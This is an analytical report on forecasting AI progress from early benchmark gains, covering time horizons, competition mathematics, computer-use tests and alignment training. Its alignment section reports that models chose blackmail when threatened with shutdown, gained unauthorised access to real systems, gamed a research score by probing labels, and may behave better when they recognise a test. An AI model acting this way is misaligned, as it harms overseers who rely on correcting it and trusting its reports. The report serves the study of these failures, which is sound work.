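| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| November 2026 | 110 days | 10 times |

Greenblatt thought a big increase in RL might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 fell well short of that, and he concluded that progress was about 50 percent faster than its historical rate, without any very large jump. Six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours, although its wide error range leaves some doubt about the exact date. The expectation of a sudden jump was wrong, but it would have been just as wrong to conclude in August that RL had little more to give.

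The most recent figure depends on new tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that its older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Few of those tasks were long, and Cotra notes that METR had estimated most of the long tasks' human completion times instead of measuring them. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. That would barely affect the doubling time if the error were the same for short and long tasks. But METR may have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the trend, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

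Doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), William Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Growth in the horizon may have exaggerated progress while the leading models were in the 2-to-30-minute range. That can't explain the faster growth since o3, which already had a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025.

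### Shorter horizons on everyday work

Time horizons are much shorter when measured on companies' own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their staff gave to models. Naam estimates that the leading model's METR-style horizon on 1 September was 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. That is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes).

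Part of the difference is because the leading model was more capable than the models in the companies' data. When Naam compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. The METR-style horizons were also converted from Epoch AI's index, not measured directly. Staff may also assign some tasks that nobody could complete as described. If more than a fifth of tasks are like that, even a perfect model would not reach 80 percent.

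These problems could shrink the gap, but they probably don't remove it. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend. Four months is a short period, but if the slower growth continues, METR's chart will become less and less useful for predicting when models can take over ordinary research work.

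Models are also visibly improving at work that calls for judgment, though this progress is harder to chart. In 2025, METR's staff judged model-designed evaluations to be "clearly below the bar". Opus 5.5's designs have now reached "borderline above the bar", though METR has not found any model's designs useful.

### How the 2025 forecasts turned out

Epoch AI expected RL to reach the limit of total training compute within about a year. xAI seems to have reached it much sooner. In July 2025 the company showed a chart in which Grok 4's RL stage used about as much compute as its pretraining. In November, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. The forecast looks about right on compute, but it is unconfirmed because none of those three companies has published the figures needed to check.

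Progress did not slow afterwards, but a rough calculation suggests that more RL compute could explain only a small part of it. The score on Epoch AI's index rose by 4.4 points from o1 to o3. Even if the tenfold increase in RL compute produced all of that gain, a fourfold increase each year would add only about 2.6 points a year, while the leading models had been gaining 14. To continue the trend, developers needed better training recipes, better base models or longer reasoning. Epoch AI had allowed for this and had said only that progress might slow.

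Ord's argument is harder to score because he set no date for a slowdown, and his main claim was about the return on RL compute. That claim may still be right if the fast progress of 2026 came from other sources. But Ord also wrote that pretraining had stalled, and that this left longer reasoning as the only practical way to turn more compute into better performance. Pretraining loss then fell quickly in 2026, at least at OpenAI. A forecaster who expected fast progress to end once RL gains required much more compute would have been too pessimistic, for much the same reason as people who extended the trend in tree search for Go.

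### One speed-up per company, or several?

This dispute began in November 2026 with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI systems helping with research. Within days of the finding, they all expected AI to outperform the best human research teams in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, the most optimistic of them had given a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029.

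That forecast depends on what caused the speed-up. If better models speed up research, which then produces better models, progress should keep accelerating. If Anthropic was instead late to adopt large-scale RL, the trend should settle at its new rate.

nostalgebraist argues for late adoption, since OpenAI had a similar speed-up when it introduced reasoning models in 2024. Anthropic's models overtook OpenAI's after their own speed-up, so a chart of the best model from any company has two apparent speed-ups, even if each company had only one.

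Suppose, as an invented example, that OpenAI's rate of improvement doubles from 6 points a year to 12, and a year later Anthropic's doubles from 7 to 14. Once Anthropic takes the lead, the best score rises by 14 points a year. A forecaster who thought the whole field had doubled its speed twice would expect about 28.

A simpler explanation for some of the change is that Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, Mythos. A larger model can bring a single jump without any lasting change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit this account, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out because they continue the faster trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous commenter, finds that a jump combined with a moderate speed-up fits well, with the trend 1.63 times as steep after the jump as before. METR's own estimate from the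 same index is 1.9 times, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). So even if the larger models explain part of the change, a substantial speed-up remains.

METR had access to much more than these scores, including data on training and interviews with staff. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's judgment that AI assistance was the main cause deserves weight because of that access, but outsiders can't check it.

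OpenAI also had capable coding agents in 2026. If those agents could double the pace of progress, its capability scores should have begun rising faster again, as they did in 2024. METR found no second acceleration to match the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. This favours nostalgebraist's account, although a slowdown in some other part of OpenAI's work could have hidden a gain from the agents.

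The two explanations make similar predictions for the next few months but different ones for late 2027. The recent trend on Anthropic's version of the index is about 29 points a year. If the company's speed-up was a one-time event, its models should gain roughly another 29 points by November 2027. If AI assistance is compounding, they should gain noticeably more, and progress in OpenAI's models should speed up as well.

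## Competition mathematics and computer use: forecasts scored against results

Forecasters published dated predictions for two benchmarks before models reached human scores. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected the best model to score about 13 percent by June 2022, but it scored 50 percent. OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer. A straight line through its first three scores puts the date for passing the human baseline five months later than the first system passed it. The best systems have now scored over 90 percent on both benchmarks, but on an index of real freelance projects, the best model does worse than a human professional more than half the time.

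### A test that looked out of reach

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics contests, 5,000 of them for testing. A program checks only the model's final answer and accepts equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2. For a rough human comparison, they gave 20 problems to each of six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. With only 20 problems, a person's true score could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

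Model size seemed to help very little. After extra training on mathematics, OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 5.4 percent with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9 percent, the best result at the time, with 1.5 billion. That is a gain of about 1.3 points per tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 40 percent would take 26 more tenfold increases, or roughly $10^{35}$ parameters, the figure Hendrycks and colleagues gave. They concluded that the field would probably need new algorithms. They also found that models did worse when they wrote out their steps before answering.

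### The 2021 forecasts

The contest in which forecasters overestimated progress on robust image classifiers also covered MATH. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the dataset's creators, organised the contest in August 2021. Between 60 and 70 people took part on the forecasting platform Hypermind, for a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. The table also shows median forecasts made a year later on Metaculus, another forecasting platform.

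| Date | Hypermind, August 2021 | Metaculus, July 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 74% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 88% | At least 94.8% |

Steinhardt was surprised in 2021 that forecasters expected more than 50 percent by 2025. The first result was far outside their 90 percent range, but it depended on Google announcing its Minerva model on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. If Google had waited until July, the best published score would still have been 6.9 percent, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Their later forecasts were much too low regardless of the announcement date.

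### What Minerva changed

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe Minerva in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They made it by further training PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters, on mathematical web pages and scientific papers, keeping the mathematical notation that earlier collections of web text had often removed. For each test problem, they showed the model four worked examples before it wrote out its own steps.

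PaLM scored 8.8 percent on MATH, and the extra training raised this to 33.6 percent. The rest of the gain came from majority voting, which brought the score to 50.3 percent. In majority voting, the model solves each problem 64 times, which takes 64 times as much computation, and submits its most common answer. This works because wrong answers tend to differ. If a model is right 30 percent of the time and never gives any particular wrong answer more than 10 percent of the time, the right answer will nearly always win the vote.

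Model size mattered much less than method. A Minerva model with 8 billion parameters scored 14.1 percent without voting, beating a PaLM model about 60 times larger. The projection of $10^{35}$ parameters correctly extended a trend, but it was a trend for models that nobody was using a year later. Hendrycks and colleagues had made the projection conditional on that trend, and they were right to call for better methods. But writing out steps, which had lowered scores in 2021, was part of why Minerva worked.

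### Forecasts after the jump

A forecaster in July 2022 had to decide whether the rapid gain would continue. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, tried several approaches:

- Extending the average pace since March 2021 gave about 85 percent for June 2023.
- On other benchmarks, smaller gains had usually followed a large early one. Steinhardt guessed that progress would be 60 percent as fast, which gave 71 percent.
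- Adding up likely improvements, such as better ways of choosing among a model's answers, also gave a median of about 71 percent.

Steinhardt's final forecast was 73 percent, close to the Metaculus median. The official result was 69.6 percent, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on step-by-step solutions. The straight-line projection was about 15 points too high, while the projection that assumed a slowdown was off by less than two points.

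The slowdown forecast's success depends partly on the contest's rules. OpenAI had also trained a second model to pick the best of many solutions, which added about 10 points, but its training data made the result ineligible. Counting that result would have put the score near 80 percent, slightly closer to the straight line than to the slowdown forecast.

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported a score of 94.8 percent on MATH for o1, the company's first full reasoning model, and said that the benchmark no longer separated the leading models. Metaculus forecasters had expected a score of 88 percent for June 2025. Metaculus also resolved a separate question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), at 94.8 percent, the best score before 2025.

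Extending the pace between June 2022 and June 2023 gives a forecast of 93 percent for September 2024, which was almost exactly right. But the method had changed again, this time to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not trained that way, solved only 60.3 percent of the problems in one attempt. As with the early forecasts for Go, the score stayed close to the forecast because of a new method.

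People with strong forecasting records did no better on this question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Superforecasters, who had done well in earlier forecasting contests, gave the MATH outcome a 9.3 percent probability, while subject experts gave it 21.4 percent. Before Minerva, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for 2024 was 55 percent.

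Across all 38 resolved questions in the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. Many of those questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, so this result is weak evidence of how well trend lines work after a sudden gain in AI.

### How OSWorld measures computer use

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks for a computer running the Ubuntu operating system, such as editing a spreadsheet or deleting a website's cookies. At each step, the model receives an image of the screen, a text description of it, or both, and replies with mouse and keyboard actions. This continues until the model finishes or runs out of steps. A script then checks the resulting files or settings, so any route to the right result counts.

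The human baseline of 72.36 percent comes from computer science students who had not used the software before and took a median of about two minutes per task. Regular users would presumably have scored higher, so the baseline is a fairly modest target.

The scale's practical minimum is also above zero, because thirty of the tasks are impossible and the correct response is to say so. A program that declared every task impossible would score 8.1 percent, only four points below the best model in April 2024.

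Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results for the version of the benchmark its developers repaired in July 2025. In the table, a framework is software that coordinates one or more models and may give them extra tools or choose the best of several attempts. The dates shown are release dates for the two Claude models and leaderboard dates for later systems.

| Date | System | Score |
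|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4, original version of the test | 12.2% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.8% |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 (framework) | 60.8% |
| October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 (framework) | 69.9% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 (framework) | 72.6% |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent (framework) | 90.2% |

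The December 2025 system was the first above the human baseline, and it chose the best of ten attempts at each task. Holo3 and Kimi K2.6 were the first individual models on this leaderboard to pass the baseline, both on 20 April 2026.

### Four curves through three points

Suppose a forecaster in the summer of 2025 had fitted curves to the first three scores in the table. Four simple curves all come within two points of every score:

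| Curve | Date it passes 72.36% | Score it predicts for August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | October 2025 | 207% |
| Saturating, ceiling 100 | February 2026 | 86% |
| Straight line | May 2026 | 80% |
| Saturating, ceiling 60 | Never | 59% |

The straight-line forecast was five months late for frameworks and one month late for individual models. The exponential forecast was two months early for frameworks but absurd by August 2026. The saturating curve with a ceiling of 100 did best overall. The date it predicted fell between the two actual dates. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0 percent on 1 August 2026. The first three scores were no evidence for this curve over the one with a ceiling of 60, which fits them slightly better.

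The dates also depend on how many steps a model is allowed to take. The 2024 models had at most 15, while the two Claude scores come from runs with up to 50. With 15 steps, the same Claude models scored only 27.1 and 31.2 percent, and a straight line through the 15-step scores doesn't reach the baseline until September 2027. Much of the early gain therefore came from letting models take more steps.

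A forecaster could avoid the change in the test by using only scores from the repaired version. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 62.9 percent on it with up to 100 steps. A line through the three Claude Sonnet models of 2025 reaches the baseline on 19 December 2025, eight days after Agent S3 did. But the line describes individual models, and it overestimated how quickly they would improve. It predicted 82 percent for 8 March 2026, when the leaderboard lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.1 percent.

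### The forecast in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, forecast that AI agents would score 65 percent on the OSWorld benchmark in mid-2025. By the end of August, the best framework had reached 60.8 percent and the best general-purpose model 43.9 percent.

Frameworks passed 65 percent in early October, about three months later than forecast. The first general-purpose model above that level on the leaderboard was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026, about eight months late. The forecast was somewhat too optimistic, but far closer than the 2021 forecasts for MATH. It covered only a few months, and models were already solving a good share of the tasks when Kokotajlo and colleagues made it.

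### What passing the human score meant

A forecaster who dismissed MATH as a school-level test would have underestimated how quickly AI systems would progress to harder mathematics. MATH checks only a short final answer to each contest problem, so o1's score of 94.8 percent did not show that a model could write a proof. But ten months later, in July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name has since helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on a previous bound of 240.

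The OSWorld result is harder to interpret. The July 2025 repair fixed more than 300 faults in the tasks, according to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*, but the 72 percent human baseline comes from the original version. Some leading systems, including the one that scored 90.2 percent, can also write code instead of only clicking and typing. Writing code may be a sensible way to finish the tasks, but it makes the score a weaker measure of how well a model handles programs that people operate by hand.

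Progress may also be slowing because few usable tasks are left. R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 85.0 percent, slightly below its predecessor, Mythos Preview, at 85.4 percent, even though Mythos 5 did better on several coding and knowledge tests. If some of the remaining tasks have faulty checks, the highest achievable score is below 100 percent.

On OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld, the size of the remaining gap depends heavily on whether unfinished tasks earn partial credit. OpenAI reports a partial-credit score of 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* lists both partial-credit scores and completion rates for two other models. Claude Opus 5 scored 68.3 percent with partial credit but completed only 31.4 percent of the tasks, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 66.9 percent and completed 32.0 percent. For someone who needs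 the whole task done, the completion rate matters, and its gap to 100 percent is more than twice as large.

In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would not merge about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a benchmark's automated tests. If that share stayed the same, even a model that passed every test would produce acceptable changes only about half the time. A forecaster therefore could not predict when 80 percent of a model's changes would be good enough to merge by extrapolating test scores alone. Models would also have to improve at whatever the maintainers objected to, which the tests don't measure.

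### A gap that is still open

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring whole jobs. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025. Later, Opus 4.6 scored 4.17 percent, Opus 4.8 8.3 percent and Fable 5 15.8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2.

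The next table extends four curves through the first and last of these scores. The middle column compares each curve with Fable 5's 15.8 percent, which is dated here to June 2026, when Anthropic released the model.

| Curve | Value in June 2026 | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 14% | December 2026 | March 2027 |
| Saturating, ceiling 100 | 16% | December 2026 | September 2027 |
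| Saturating, ceiling 60 | 20% | February 2027 | Never |
| Straight line | 26% | February 2027 | March 2028 |

The choice of curve hardly affects the date for 50 percent, because that target is less than nine points away. For 90 percent, one curve never reaches the target, and the others give dates a year apart. The June score counts against the straight line and slightly favours the saturating curve with a ceiling of 100. It doesn't rule out a lower ceiling, especially since the Center for AI Safety also improved the software around the models between tests.

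All four forecasts also rely heavily on one model, Fable 5.2. Anthropic's table lists both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21 percent. Without Fable 5.2, the best score would have risen by only about one percentage point a month since June, and a straight line at that pace would not reach 50 percent until early 2029.

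## Alignment training: near-perfect test scores that did not always carry over

Alignment training aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, for example by not deceiving people or misusing its access to a computer. Some test scores have improved very quickly. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs of one test, but every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 until at least May 2026 scored perfectly on the same test, according to Anthropic's summary *Teaching Claude why*. In the summer of 2026, however, Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems.

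A model that solves every problem in MATH has no room left to improve on that benchmark, but alignment training aims for good behaviour in every situation a model meets, including many that no test contains. Even in situations just like the test, a model that passes 1,000 independent trials could still have a true failure rate of 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Rare failures can determine whether a system is safe, as they do in driving. A perfect score puts no limit on the failure rate in situations unlike the test.

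### A measure that needs known answers

Developers have largely relied on people to judge whether a model's answers are good. This stops working if a model produces, say, a million lines of complicated code that nobody can check. In July 2023, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on this problem, said in a podcast interview that his team aimed to work out how to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by mid-2027 (AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). The team would first build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then ask it to solve the harder problem. The date was a goal rather than an extrapolation, since the team's best-known results came out only in December 2023.

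In those experiments, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the place of the human supervisor:

1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, mistakes included, and train a much stronger model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, which here is a measured score and not a fitted one.

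Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S_{\text{student}} - S_{\text{weak}}}{S_{\text{ceiling}} - S_{\text{weak}}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones. The measure is sensitive to noise when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow. With a ceiling of 65, one extra point for the student raises the PGR by 0.2.

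Calculating a PGR requires correct answers, which nobody will have for work that people can't check. Researchers can use PGR to compare methods, but not to confirm that a method has worked on a model that people can't supervise.

### Different tasks, different trends

Burns and colleagues used models from GPT-4's family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They tested them on chess puzzles, 22 sets of language questions, and reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Reward modelling was the closest of the three to real alignment training, because developers use such predictions as the score in reinforcement learning.

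| Task | Share of the gap recovered | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the gap is small | Falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | No improvement |

A forecaster who saw only the language results could have concluded that stronger models would be easier to supervise, but the chess results suggested the opposite. The share was lowest on the task that mattered most for alignment.

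Other methods improved the results, but each on only some of the tasks. One added a term to the loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers when they conflicted with the supervisor's. On the language questions, this raised the typical PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Another method used a chain of models of increasing size, each supervising the next. This improved results on chess but made little difference on the language questions and none on reward modelling.

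When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy on reward modelling often rose at first and then fell, because it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. A measurement taken early in training would have made the method look better than it was.

Burns and colleagues also explain why supervising superhuman models could be harder than supervising the students in their experiments. The students' pretraining data included many examples of people doing these tasks well, but no such examples exist for superhuman work. Future models may also be better at imitating human mistakes than these students were at imitating a small model's mistakes.

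### Nine agents and $18,000

Anthropic, where Leike now leads an alignment team, tried part of the automated-researcher plan in 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Jiaxin Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise the PGR. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the task was again to predict which chat answers people prefer. Each copy proposed methods, ran experiments, sent its predictions to a server for scoring, and shared its findings with the others.

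Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, since two people working eight hours a day for a week put in only 112 hours. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts, so 0.97 is the best of many tries on the same test.

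Results on new tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code, though the code score was still twice the human result. A second method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. That method relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

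The researchers then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report says it had reached 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the 0.97 method would have done. The method corrects the supervisor's labels using the strong model's own preferences, which were too weak to help in this setting. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for the preferences too crudely, by having the model pick A or B without reasoning first.

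The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge, or changed a single prediction and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found, none of which they had predicted.

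### Training on the test, and training on reasons

In the blackmail test, a model works as an agent in a fictional company, learns that the company will shut it down, and finds compromising information about the person responsible. Anthropic's earlier alignment training had consisted mostly of chat, without tools or independent work. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that in such unfamiliar situations the model relied on its pretraining and acted like an AI in a science fiction story. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less in one of these tests when the AI in the scenario was named Claude.

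They gave Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage of research or framing someone for a crime, averaged over three tests:

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
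| Advising users on the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

From the third result to the fourth, almost three times as much data cut misbehaviour by about two-thirds. If the rate stayed inversely proportional to the amount of data, 850 million tokens would bring it down to 0.1 percent. That could well be a good forecast of the test score, but it would be almost no use for predicting behaviour in a wider range of situations, because training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits that covered such a range.

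The advice data did better. In these conversations, a user is tempted to break a rule or avoid oversight, and the model helps them think it through. The model itself faces no dilemma and takes no action, so the data is much less like the tests, yet it matched the best test result with a twenty-eighth of the tokens. The model trained on it also had the best overall audit result. The quality of the answers was crucial. Misbehaviour rose to 19 percent when Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why).

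In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The starting rate is higher than those in the table because the comparison model had received only a little general chat training, so the results can't be compared directly. None of the stories were specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. They expected more documents to lower the rate further, but these two rates aren't enough to estimate how far.

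Kutasov and colleagues tested whether later training would erase these gains by putting several versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour. The versions trained on constitutional documents kept their advantage. That is encouraging, but this reinforcement learning was itself a form of alignment training, so the result doesn't show that the gains would survive long training on tasks that reward results however they are achieved. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods prevent a model from learning to cheat on such tasks.

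### Failures outside the tests

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey, who leads work at Anthropic on what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the failure of training on similar dilemmas, and is a reason not to treat the success of the advice data as typical.

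On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a security test. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, and in the first three cases a configuration error had given them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The blackmail test would have given little warning of these problems, because it mainly measures what a model does when its survival or goals are threatened.

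A model may also do well because it recognises a test. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by a Google DeepMind team, describes how Lindsey's team then altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being evaluated. Kutasov and colleagues give a simpler explanation for some of the improvement, which is that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 is the only other released model that Anthropic trained this way. In situations very different from those dilemmas, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

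Failures may also become harder to detect. According to Lindsey, Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If fewer of a model's failures show up in what it writes, the number detected could fall because detection has weakened.

### The case for optimism

The strongest evidence that alignment gains can carry over comes from a second experiment with automated researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten problems, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, in small open models. For each problem, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks at once. Their measure resembles PGR, except that the ceiling is a perfect score:

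$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{before}}}{1 - S_{\text{before}}}$$

The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any score fails to improve. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. They also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, did better in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over. Together with Kutasov and colleagues' results, this suggests that varied training and varied tests matter.

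Along with these gains, scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass the study's check, which could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. This was much better than the earlier result on Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 5 worked directly on the large model and didn't have to transfer a method from a small one. It also optimised for the same kind of simulated conversation that was used for the final score.

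Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that developers only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they have reason to trust, rather than having to align superintelligence themselves. They can check the model's work because it is in their own field. Developers also get many attempts, since they can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve, as Leike points out in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. On this view, a failure like the blackmail result is useful because it showed Anthropic what its training had left out while the models were still too weak to do catastrophic harm.

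Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), but remained very worried about future ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, questions whether people could check an automated researcher's work. Much of alignment research has no clear standard of success, so even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could produce a convincing safety case that is badly wrong. The agents in both Anthropic experiments had a numerical score to raise, so neither experiment tested this problem.

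### What would justify predicting success

A forecaster can reasonably predict that a well-understood failure will stay rare in situations like the ones developers test. To predict that the remaining misbehaviour will disappear, the forecaster would need to see a downward trend in audits that weren't used for training or for choosing between methods. Those audits would need new scenarios each time, which the model couldn't tell from real use. Kutasov and colleagues' audits come closest, but they compare a few training sets and don't measure how misbehaviour falls as a training set grows.

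The curve would also have to hold for later models. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss before training finished, but none of these alignment experiments included an equivalent test, which would predict a larger model's audit results from those of smaller ones. Chen and colleagues' 4.7-fold increase in size is only about two-thirds of an order of magnitude, and gains can depend on the model as well as its size. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour on a broad range of tests. It found similar results on one open model but much weaker ones on others, perhaps because the training data was too poor for newer models or because those models had less room to improve.

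Data from real use would help most, such as the number of serious incidents per million tasks, counted the same way for each new model. If that rate fell steadily across several models, matching the fall in the audits, it would show that the audits measure something relevant. But this evidence would only cover models whose misbehaviour people can recognise. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, argues that monitoring and training against harmful behaviour will probably break down once people can't recognise it even when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and several methods could fail at about the same time. Incident counts might keep falling past that point because people would no longer recognise some of the incidents.

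## When the inference held and when it failed

Forecasts based on early gains have mostly failed in two ways. They predicted too early a date when a score improved faster than the ability it was meant to measure, as in driving, and usually too late a date when researchers found a better method, as in competition mathematics.

Every such forecast relies on assumptions about the measure, the curve, the inputs and the method. The last column of the table lists those that failed.

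| Case | Early gain | Forecast or extended trend | Outcome | Error | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
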